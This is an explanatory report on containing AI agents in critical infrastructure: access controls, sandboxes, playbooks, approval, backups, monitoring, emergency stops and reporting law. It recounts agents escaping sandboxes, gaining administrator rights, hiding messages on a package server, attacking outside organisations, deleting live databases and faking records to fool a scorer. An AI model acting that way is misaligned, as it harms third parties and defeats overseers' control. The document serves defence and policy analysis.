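Physical processes also limit how quickly harm can build up. Suppose an agent switches off the pump that fills a town's water tank, and the tank holds six hours' supply. The town still has water for six hours, even if the agent sends the same command 900 times. Other processes provide no such delay. An electrical breaker opens in a fraction of a second, and a damaged transformer or large motor can take months to replace. The time available to respond depends on the equipment, so an operator has to work it out for each process.

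A *safety interlock* prevents a dangerous state regardless of the control system's commands. For example, a pressure switch may cut power to a pump before a pipe bursts. An interlock restrains an agent very well if it is wired directly into the equipment, but if it is a program on the same network, an agent with enough access might change it.

Interlocks protect people and equipment, not the service. They usually work by shutting something down, so an agent that keeps triggering the pump's pressure switch could leave the town without water even if every safety device works as intended.

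Staff may be able to keep the service going by hand if they know how, there are enough of them to reach every site, and they have readings they can trust. A utility with sixty pumping stations and four operators on duty could run only a few of the stations manually. During the August attacks on American water utilities, operators temporarily had no reliable readings.

An agent can interrupt a critical service without reaching operational technology. Hospitals, banks and airlines run largely on ordinary servers and office software, which have few physical limits and usually no interlocks. These services may be easier to disrupt than a power station, although restoring them mostly means recovering data and software.

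### The November 2026 outages

A week of failures in November 2026 showed how much depends on such systems and how readily people blame AI when the systems fail. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations given for the failures.

| Date | Organisation | What stopped or slowed down | Stated cause |
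|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools around the world | A server upgrade failed, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the United States, for more than four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' payments, and some payments from other people to their accounts | A software bug |
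| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | An internal network for classified communication | Maintenance, including security patches |

The summary of *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), published in The Week on 18 November, linked the disruptions to a wave of panic-buying. But the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them. Microsoft said that neither AI nor agents caused its outage.

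The outage at the National Security Agency has the strongest case for a connection with AI. In October, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the agency, did not come back up as expected after this patching. If he is right, AI contributed by helping to find flaws that people then had to fix quickly. No agent ran out of control, so an "AI outage" in this sense is entirely different from the Hugging Face break-in.

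The timing is weak evidence of a common cause. Large organisations often have outages, and some will fall close together by chance. People also pay more attention to outages after the first few, so Marriott's sign-in problems on 17 November might have attracted little notice in another month.

Blaming the wrong cause also leads to the wrong repair. Removing every AI agent from Microsoft would not have fixed a defect that had been in its network since the summer. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, calls the fact that these were not attacks "the scary part". That is reasonable, because keeping intruders out doesn't protect an organisation from its own updates.

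To attribute an outage to an agent, an investigator would need records showing that the agent's account made a change and that this change caused the outage. A company's denial isn't proof, because a company would have a reason to hide an outage that its own agent caused. Outsiders would need to see the same records to check Microsoft's statement.

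## Limiting what an agent can reach and what it can undo

Operators can limit beforehand what an agent is able to damage, even if they cannot predict what it will do. Some controls work regardless of the prompt because ordinary software or a person enforces them instead of the model. However, operators can misconfigure any of these controls, and most make the agent slower or less useful.

### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

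To apply least privilege, the online shop could give its maintenance agent an account that can measure disk use and delete files in two folders, one for temporary files and one for old logs. The server would refuse any other request from that account.

Permissions rarely match tasks so neatly. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The guidance describes an agent that installs security patches and can therefore change files almost anywhere on a company's computers. An insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The permission that lets the agent install the patch also lets it delete the logs, which investigators might later need.

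Software can also check an agent's permissions only once, at the start, and keep relying on that result after someone has taken over one of the agent's tools. ASD recommends checking every request. The main drawback of least privilege is the work of finding out what each task needs and updating the permissions when the task changes. If an account has too little access, the agent can't continue, and the quickest fix is to give it more access than it needs. According to Abdelwahab, the token at PocketOS had the broadest access Railway offers.

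A separate service can also issue a credential when a task begins and cancel it when the task ends. If the shop's clean-up takes 30 minutes a night, the credential works for about 2% of the day, and a copy left in a file no longer works by morning. This would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which relied on a long-lived token.

A short-lived credential does not limit the damage an agent can do before it expires, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. An agent may also turn a weak credential into a stronger one. Many agents in OpenAI's test environment shared a single credential for the package server, and OpenAI found that some had exploited a flaw in the server to exchange it for administrator rights. Short-lived credentials can also interrupt legitimate work. Every agent stops if the service that issues them fails, and a credential may expire partway through a long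 job, such as moving a hospital's records, and leave it half finished.

### Test systems, sandboxes and network limits

A company can have an agent work on a copy of the live system so that its mistakes don't affect the live one. This works only if the copy has its own storage, accounts and credentials. The agent at PocketOS was working in staging, but the token it found also worked on the live database. The company also has to pay for the copy and keep it up to date, because a change that works on an outdated copy may still fail on the live system. A hospital would also have to fill its copy with invented patient records.

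A sandbox gives a program its own files and processes and hides the rest of the computer from it. In the AgentWorm experiment, OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the self-spreading attack completely. But sandboxes can have flaws. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Operators also have to let agents reach some systems outside the sandbox, since an agent needs access to a live server to repair it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

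Outbound network limits let an agent contact only the addresses its task requires. They can prevent it from attacking third parties, sending stolen data out or fetching new instructions from an attacker. These limits blocked one of the two OpenAI agents when it tried to reach the internet directly, but it then got out through the package server, which it was allowed to contact. By then OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new tests, closed the flaw used in June and restricted what agents could request from the server, but the server had another flaw that nobody knew about. Any service that agents can contact and that can itself reach the internet needs as much protection as the firewall.

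Anthropic's tests failed for a simpler reason. Nobody had confirmed that the limits existed. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the open connection. It later assessed all four incidents and concluded that none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

In the same assessment, Anthropic revises its earlier view that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that they acted recklessly. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation, but even a much lower rate would be too high for an operator to rely on the model's restraint.

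AISI drew the same lesson from its own incident, and its staff must now justify giving a test internet access, which used to be the default for this kind of test. These limits slow the work, because a coding agent without the internet cannot look up documentation or install a package unless someone has stored a local copy. In its first statement on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it had accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls.

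### Handing changes to a fixed procedure

These controls are hardest to apply when the agent's job is to fix a live system. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft describe one solution in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Their system governs agents that help run a cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres. The agents can read information from the core platform and the network devices but cannot directly change either. To make a change, an agent must hand it to a *playbook*, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested in advance.

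Suppose an engineer asks an agent to investigate a failing link between two data centres.

1. Each of the agent's requests carries the engineer's identity, the agent's own identity and details of the task, such as the incident it belongs to. The agent gets only the access that all three allow.
2. The agent reads measurements and device settings, and concludes that someone should switch off a faulty port.
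3. It cannot send that command itself, so it chooses a playbook for switching off ports and supplies the name of the port.
4. The playbook carries out its steps under a separate identity that can make only certain changes. Extra permission to change a configuration lasts at most eight hours.
5. The riskiest changes need several people to approve each operation, and an agent cannot start that process.

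In set notation, where ∩ means what the sets have in common, step 1 is:

agent's access = engineer's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ limits of the task

The agent does not gain an administrator's permissions when an administrator uses it. The system checks each request at five levels and can refuse it at any of them.

| Level | What the system checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the requester may use the platform at all | Must belong to a certain security group |
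| Tool | Which service the agent wants | The network map, but not the service that passes commands to devices |
| Function | Which operation | Looking up a device, but not changing its configuration |
| Parameter | Which values | No environment whose name begins with "prod" |
| Context | The circumstances | Only during an active incident, and on at most 10 devices |

An attacker who plants an instruction in an incident report can only affect the network by making the agent request an existing playbook with permitted values. The agent cannot write its own destructive command and run it on a device.

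The agent can still choose the wrong playbook or the wrong port, and a reviewed procedure will then switch off a healthy link. A good playbook would have its own checks, such as one that blocks switching off the last working connection to a data centre. The rule about names beginning with "prod" protects only correctly named systems. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns cannot express every limit an operator might want. Their agents can also write to telemetry systems, which hold the network's measurements, and to some corporate tools. An agent that corrupted the measurements could mislead the engineers and other agents that use them.

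The system had been running for eight months, with more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks. The agents performed about 450 operations a day, and the playbooks ran 1,474 times in the period measured. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day at that volume.

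These results are good evidence that the design is practical, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand an attack. Malik and colleagues report no test in which anyone deliberately tried to defeat it. They note that agents regularly made mistaken calls to tools they did not have, so many of the 47 attempts may have been ordinary mistakes. Even if the 47 had been a random sample of attacks, blocking them all would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% (0.94⁴⁷ ≈ 0.05). The count of unauthorised changes also leaves out authorised playbooks that ran on the wrong device, and the study does not report how often that happened. The setting was a cloud network, so the results may not apply to pumps or breakers.

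The design also takes a lot of work to maintain. Engineers have to write a playbook for each kind of change, and an unfamiliar fault may not have one. An agent can act only while the engineer it works for is logged in, which is a problem when something fails overnight. Each team writes the access rules for its own service. This cut the typical time to change a rule from 5.3 days to 0.8, but it relies on every team knowing enough about security to write good rules.

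### Human approval and why people stop reading

With an approval control, the harness pauses before a risky action, shows it to a person and continues only if they agree. The person can notice that a request makes no sense even when no rule prohibits it, but the control fails if they agree without looking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those commands are presumably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. A controlled study gives better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

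Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier in *auto mode*, a setting in which software approves or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so an engineer protecting a real hospital might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Its data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.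 This evidence is weaker than the test, because users choose the mode themselves and the two groups may have been doing different work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

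People may be more careful when an agent asks for approval less often. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently reading them. Railway's built-in agent similarly collects destructive changes for the user to review before any take effect.

ASD advises operators to decide in advance which actions need approval, rather than leave that choice to the agent. Its examples are system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. The wording of the approval request also matters. Grigorev might have refused the deletion at DataTalks.Club if he had learned from a server message that the command would remove the live database and its backups.

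Approval also takes time, but Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This recommendation is compatible with its study if requests to approve such changes are rare enough for people to read them.

### Delayed deletion and backups the agent cannot touch

If every other control fails, delayed deletion may still let the operator undo the damage. The system hides the data at once but keeps it for a set period, during which the owner can restore it. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway has extended its 48-hour delay to requests from programs, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

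A delay on deletions helps only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. The rental businesses discovered the loss on Saturday, but an office that closes for the weekend would have found out too late. The delay also does nothing if the agent overwrites good records with wrong ones. It requires extra storage, and a company that has to erase someone's personal data quickly may need an exception, which an agent could misuse.

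Backups cover a longer period and can reverse bad changes as well as deletions. To survive an agent's mistake, they need to be in a separate account that the agent never has credentials for, preferably on storage that blocks all deletions until a fixed date. Neither PocketOS nor DataTalks.Club had recent backups of its own that met this standard.

Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose up to a day of work, and the service stays down while staff restore it. Staff also have to practise restoring, or they may find out during an emergency that the copies are incomplete. If an intruder has tampered with the backups, as the French-speaking hacktivist did, restoring them can let the intruder back in.

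Many actions cannot be undone: a company cannot retrieve stolen records or unsend an email. An agent may also be unable to reverse changes it made in someone else's system. In a notice of 11 August, ASD (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back.

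### Official advice to operators

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most specific advice on industrial equipment. Nine agencies in seven countries published it on 3 December 2025, and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, led the work with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). It covers machine learning, language models and agents. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before staff notice it.

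CISA also recommends moving data out of the industrial network instead of giving an AI system a permanent connection into it. A water utility could copy its pump readings to an outside server over a one-way link. An agent on that server could study the readings and recommend a change, but could not send a command to a pump. If someone hijacked the agent, the utility would get bad advice, which is much less dangerous than bad commands. The drawback is that a person has to carry out every recommendation.

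Operators should test an AI system away from live equipment, first with simulated controllers and then with real hardware. They also need a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and staff who still know how to work without the AI. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose that skill. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so CISA tells buyers to ask whether the device can work offline and whether they can switch the AI off.

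In May 2026, ASD and its partners advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad access, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. In July, ASD (2026) gave similar advice on agents used for cyber defence, including minimum permissions and human approval for high-impact actions.

CISA describes its principles as voluntary, and neither of the two joint documents measures how much any control reduces harm. Both rely heavily on human approval, which Anthropic's study suggests works less well when operators ask for it too often. According to the May guidance, agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure, so many operators have probably already gone beyond low-risk tasks. For them, a design like Microsoft's, in which agents diagnose faults but cannot change the equipment directly, is more realistic than a ban.

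### Four cases against the controls

The table estimates what each control would have done in four of the cases. The Amazon Q entries assume that the hacker's prompt had worked. Entries marked "reported" are based on what happened or on the company's own analysis, and the rest are inferences.

| Control | Amazon Q | PocketOS | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Stop | Stop | Little effect | Reduced the harm (reported) |
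| Short-lived credentials | Uncertain | Stop | Reduce in one incident | Reduce |
| Separate test and live systems | Reduce | Stop | Little effect without network limits | Little effect |
| Sandbox | Reduce | Stop, if it hid the token | No effect (reported) | Failed (reported) |
| Outbound network limits | Reduce | Stop, if they blocked Railway | Stop (reported) | Failed (reported) |
| Approval of risky actions | Reduce | Uncertain | Automatic check: stop two of the three main incidents (reported) | Little effect |
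| Delayed deletion | Reduce | Reduce to a short outage | Little effect | No effect |
| Protected backups | Reduce | Reduced the harm (reported) | Little effect | No effect |

In the Amazon Q case, least privilege applies to the token in AWS's build system. The other controls would have had to work on each customer's computer, where they could have limited the loss. PocketOS had the most ways to avoid its accident, and several would have taken little effort.

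Delayed deletion and backups do little in the last two columns because most of the harm there was theft or unauthorised access. Anthropic did report in its later assessment that Opus 4.7 deleted some records, which the victim could have restored from a backup. At Hugging Face, least privilege helped after the break-in, when access rules stopped one agent from reaching more secrets. Human approval would have been impractical in that test because OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents.

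OpenAI's test also shows the limits of combining controls. An agent skilled enough to break one control is more likely than average to break the next, so the failures are not independent. If a sandbox and a firewall each failed against 10% of attacks, more than the 1% expected from independent failures would get past both. The agent could also keep trying, so that figure would grow until someone stopped it.

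## Detecting, stopping and reporting a runaway agent

When preventive limits fail, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices and whether they can stop the agent. In the 2026 test incidents, it took between three days and eight months for anyone to notice.

### What an operator can watch

An operator can monitor an agent's network traffic, its use of credentials, its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works.

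AISI discovered its case through network traffic on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. An agent that attacks over ordinary web connections is harder to detect, especially if it is allowed to use the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether they could use their logs to distinguish an autonomous attack from routine automated traffic. Network monitoring would miss an agent that deleted the online shop's database from the server it was already working on.

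Unusual use of credentials revealed OpenAI's agents on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged odd requests linked to the package server's accounts. In the shop, a maintenance account that logs in to one server every night should attract attention if it logs in to another. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys for an intruder to find. One example would be a fake password that no legitimate program uses. Tripwires should cause few false alarms, but they detect only agents that use the decoys.

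A monitor can also read an agent's tool calls before or after the harness runs them. Only a check beforehand could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tested its commercial automatic reviewer on some of the runs involved in the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

A model's written reasoning can give the earliest warning, because the model may describe a plan before acting on it. But the victim of an attack never sees this reasoning; Hugging Face could see only the traffic, logins and actions on its own machines. Agents can evade any of these kinds of monitoring, so an operator should not depend on just one.

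### How long detection took

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic's first three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the attacks | 25 July | 11 July, at Hugging Face | April |
| What exposed them | Alert about traffic through Tor | Alert about unusual use of credentials | Review of old test records |
| Discovery | 28 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 24 July |
| Delay | 3 days | 8 days | About three months for the earliest |
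| Response | Ended all runs and isolated machines within about an hour | Began containment on 19–20 July; shut down the last related model on 29 July | Stopped all cyber tests on 23 July |

AISI's response was the quickest, but the hour it took is counted from the alert, and by then the agents had been active for three days. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from its general security monitoring and that it had no monitoring of the test itself. The attack might have gone on for longer if the agent had not turned to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that later that day the institute disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

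Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did. OpenAI's alert, about the agents' activity inside its own network, came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out and after it had announced the break-in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Anthropic had records of its incidents but did not search them until OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims it was initially able to reach had not noticed anything. Lowenstein Sandler warns that logs no one queries are useful only for reconstructing events afterward. The fastest response in those cases came from outside Anthropic, when PyPI's automatic security systems removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic's fourth case, from January, came to light only in September.

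These figures cover only the incidents that somebody eventually found. An organisation with poor monitoring might have nothing to report.

### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before 19 July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

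After the package server failed on 4 July, another alert led responders to an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing then resumed, and agents soon regained internet access.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This is a little harsh on the July responders, who did a good deal, but they repaired the server without dealing with the agents that had broken into it. The monitoring tool had worked, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though other staff had seen it in May and June.

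The June decision was also harder to get right than it looks in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so a port sweep could have looked like normal behaviour.

### Turning an alert into a pause

In June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed what responders should do when they are unsure. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

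OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is building tools to halt every test of a given type across the company, and it wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-scope action as it happens. Anthropic plans to monitor its test records more continuously and check its suppliers more strictly.

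OpenAI's two half-hour periods add up to an hour. That could have made a large difference at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one machine to several groups of servers. It would be far too slow for an agent that makes one wrong change every two seconds, or 1,800 in an hour. The operator of such an agent needs a check before each action, or a limit on how many changes the agent can make.

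Pausing a test also does little harm beyond delaying research, but a hospital would need a safe way to pause before adopting such a rule.

### Would reasoning monitors have raised the alarm?

Before the break-in, OpenAI used monitors that read models' reasoning in many of its training runs and for most of its internal coding agents, but not in the tests where the attack began. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

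The finding suggests that the agents' reasoning contained clear signs of what they were doing. It is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next attack, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and had improved its monitoring during the investigation to recognise this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

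A retrospective test also leaves out the false alarms that staff would have had to handle at the time. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day and 100 of them take part in an attack. A monitor that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the agents not involved would produce 90 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 8% of the alerts would be real, and staff could hardly investigate them all within 30 minutes.

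*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank cep, makes a similar objection. It argues that a signal appearing across millions of runs has no usable hit rate, and notes that OpenAI's first useful evidence came from infrastructure data instead. The claim about hit rates is probably too strong for a large group of agents, because a monitor needs to catch only one of them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of catching each one, it would have had a 99.9% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰). OpenAI could therefore set a strict threshold that causes few false alarms and still detect a large attack, though perhaps not until many agents had joined. That threshold would be much less useful against a single agent.

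### Stopping an agent completely

An agent may ignore a message telling it to stop, and may keep running elsewhere after staff shut down one process. A sound emergency stop therefore has five parts.

1. **Cut the network.** This protects other organisations and stops stolen data from leaving. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all outbound connections from its research sandboxes. An agent can still delete files on the machine it is using.
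2. **End all related runs.** Other agents may share the same accounts, messages or instructions. AISI stopped every related test, not just the run that had set off the alert. OpenAI believed that it had shut down the whole family of models behind the attack by 23 July, but then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.
3. **Revoke credentials.** This includes any that the agent found or created. If the agent has copied the key that a system uses to sign credentials, responders have to replace that key too. A leftover signing key let agents back into OpenAI's package server on 19 July.
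4. **Preserve records before rebuilding anything.** Among files saved from an outside account that the agents had used, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped the companies realise that they were probably looking at the same incident.
5. **Check for leftover access.** OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

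The best order of steps depends on the harm. If an agent is deleting patient records, staff should end its process first. If it is attacking another company, disconnecting it from the network may be faster and leaves more evidence intact. In either case, staff should not spend an hour copying records while the agent is still running.

An emergency stop can also interrupt the service that staff are trying to protect. If a hospital's agent shares an account with the appointment system, revoking the agent's credentials will stop that system too. Giving each agent its own account avoids this. Staff should practise the procedure, because a hurried response can make matters worse, as Knight Capital's did.

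### Reporting laws in California and New York

At least two of the organisations that Claude attacked learned about it only when Anthropic told them. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their contracts with AI suppliers require notice of such incidents. But an agent can attack an organisation that has no contract with the agent's developer, and then the victim has to rely on the developer to tell it voluntarily or on the law to require notice.

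California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

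Under California's SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of OpenAI's agents faked records to fool an automatic scorer, but it is debatable whether that qualifies. The law may therefore not have required a report on any of the 2026 test incidents.

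California's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it does not make developers look for incidents. Anthropic told the victims three days after it identified the attacks, which would be quick under either law, but the earliest attack was already about three months old.

### The EU's inquiry and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act places wider duties on providers of models that pose systemic risks. They must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure, according to Nemko Digital. The European Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among the risks, Fortune (2026) reports. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual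 turnover, whichever is higher.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission's AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its questions to leading developers include whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a second round, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Taiwanese outlet 短新聞 reports in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (2026) that the companies' second replies arrived on 24 November and that the Commission refused to publish the number of incidents.

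On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

A case could fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to these activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act could apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official thinks the Hugging Face case could qualify because the company has customers in the EU. Bloomberg's sources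 suggested the Commission could also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

Scannell's reading is simpler, since the agents were plainly taking tests when they attacked. But under that reading, the Act might not apply to a developer even if its agent shut down a European hospital during a test. That is a good reason for the law to cover escaped agents, but it does not prove that the present law does.

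The Commission may also find it harder to apply Europe's reporting rules to some models than to others. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach, which OpenAI never intended to release. The case for applying them to GPT-5.6 Sol is probably stronger because OpenAI sells it.

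### Criminal liability for the person behind the prompt

The law is clearer when a person deliberately uses an agent to cause damage. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly causing a command to be transmitted. The offender does not have to write the command. If the shop's disgruntled employee tells the agent to wipe the customer database, permission to use the agent is unlikely to be a defence, because it did not include permission to destroy the shop's data.

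A person can also be guilty under Britain's Computer Misuse Act if they know they are doing something unauthorised to a computer and are reckless about whether that will stop it working properly. If the act creates a significant risk of serious harm, such as loss of life, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

Prosecutors would have more trouble proving intent against someone who provoked an attack only by giving an agent an impossible task and loose instructions. The person's messages to friends could show intent, and so could repeating the task after seeing the agent attack someone in an earlier run. Investigators would need the prompts and tool calls from every run, which is another reason to preserve them during an emergency stop.

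Neither offence fits Grigorev's deletion of DataTalks.Club's database, because he had the authority to delete it and did so by mistake. There is also no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face, so an offence based on intentional damage is a poor fit. Hugging Face might still be able to sue for its losses, and the case would probably depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, including in how its staff handled the June alert.
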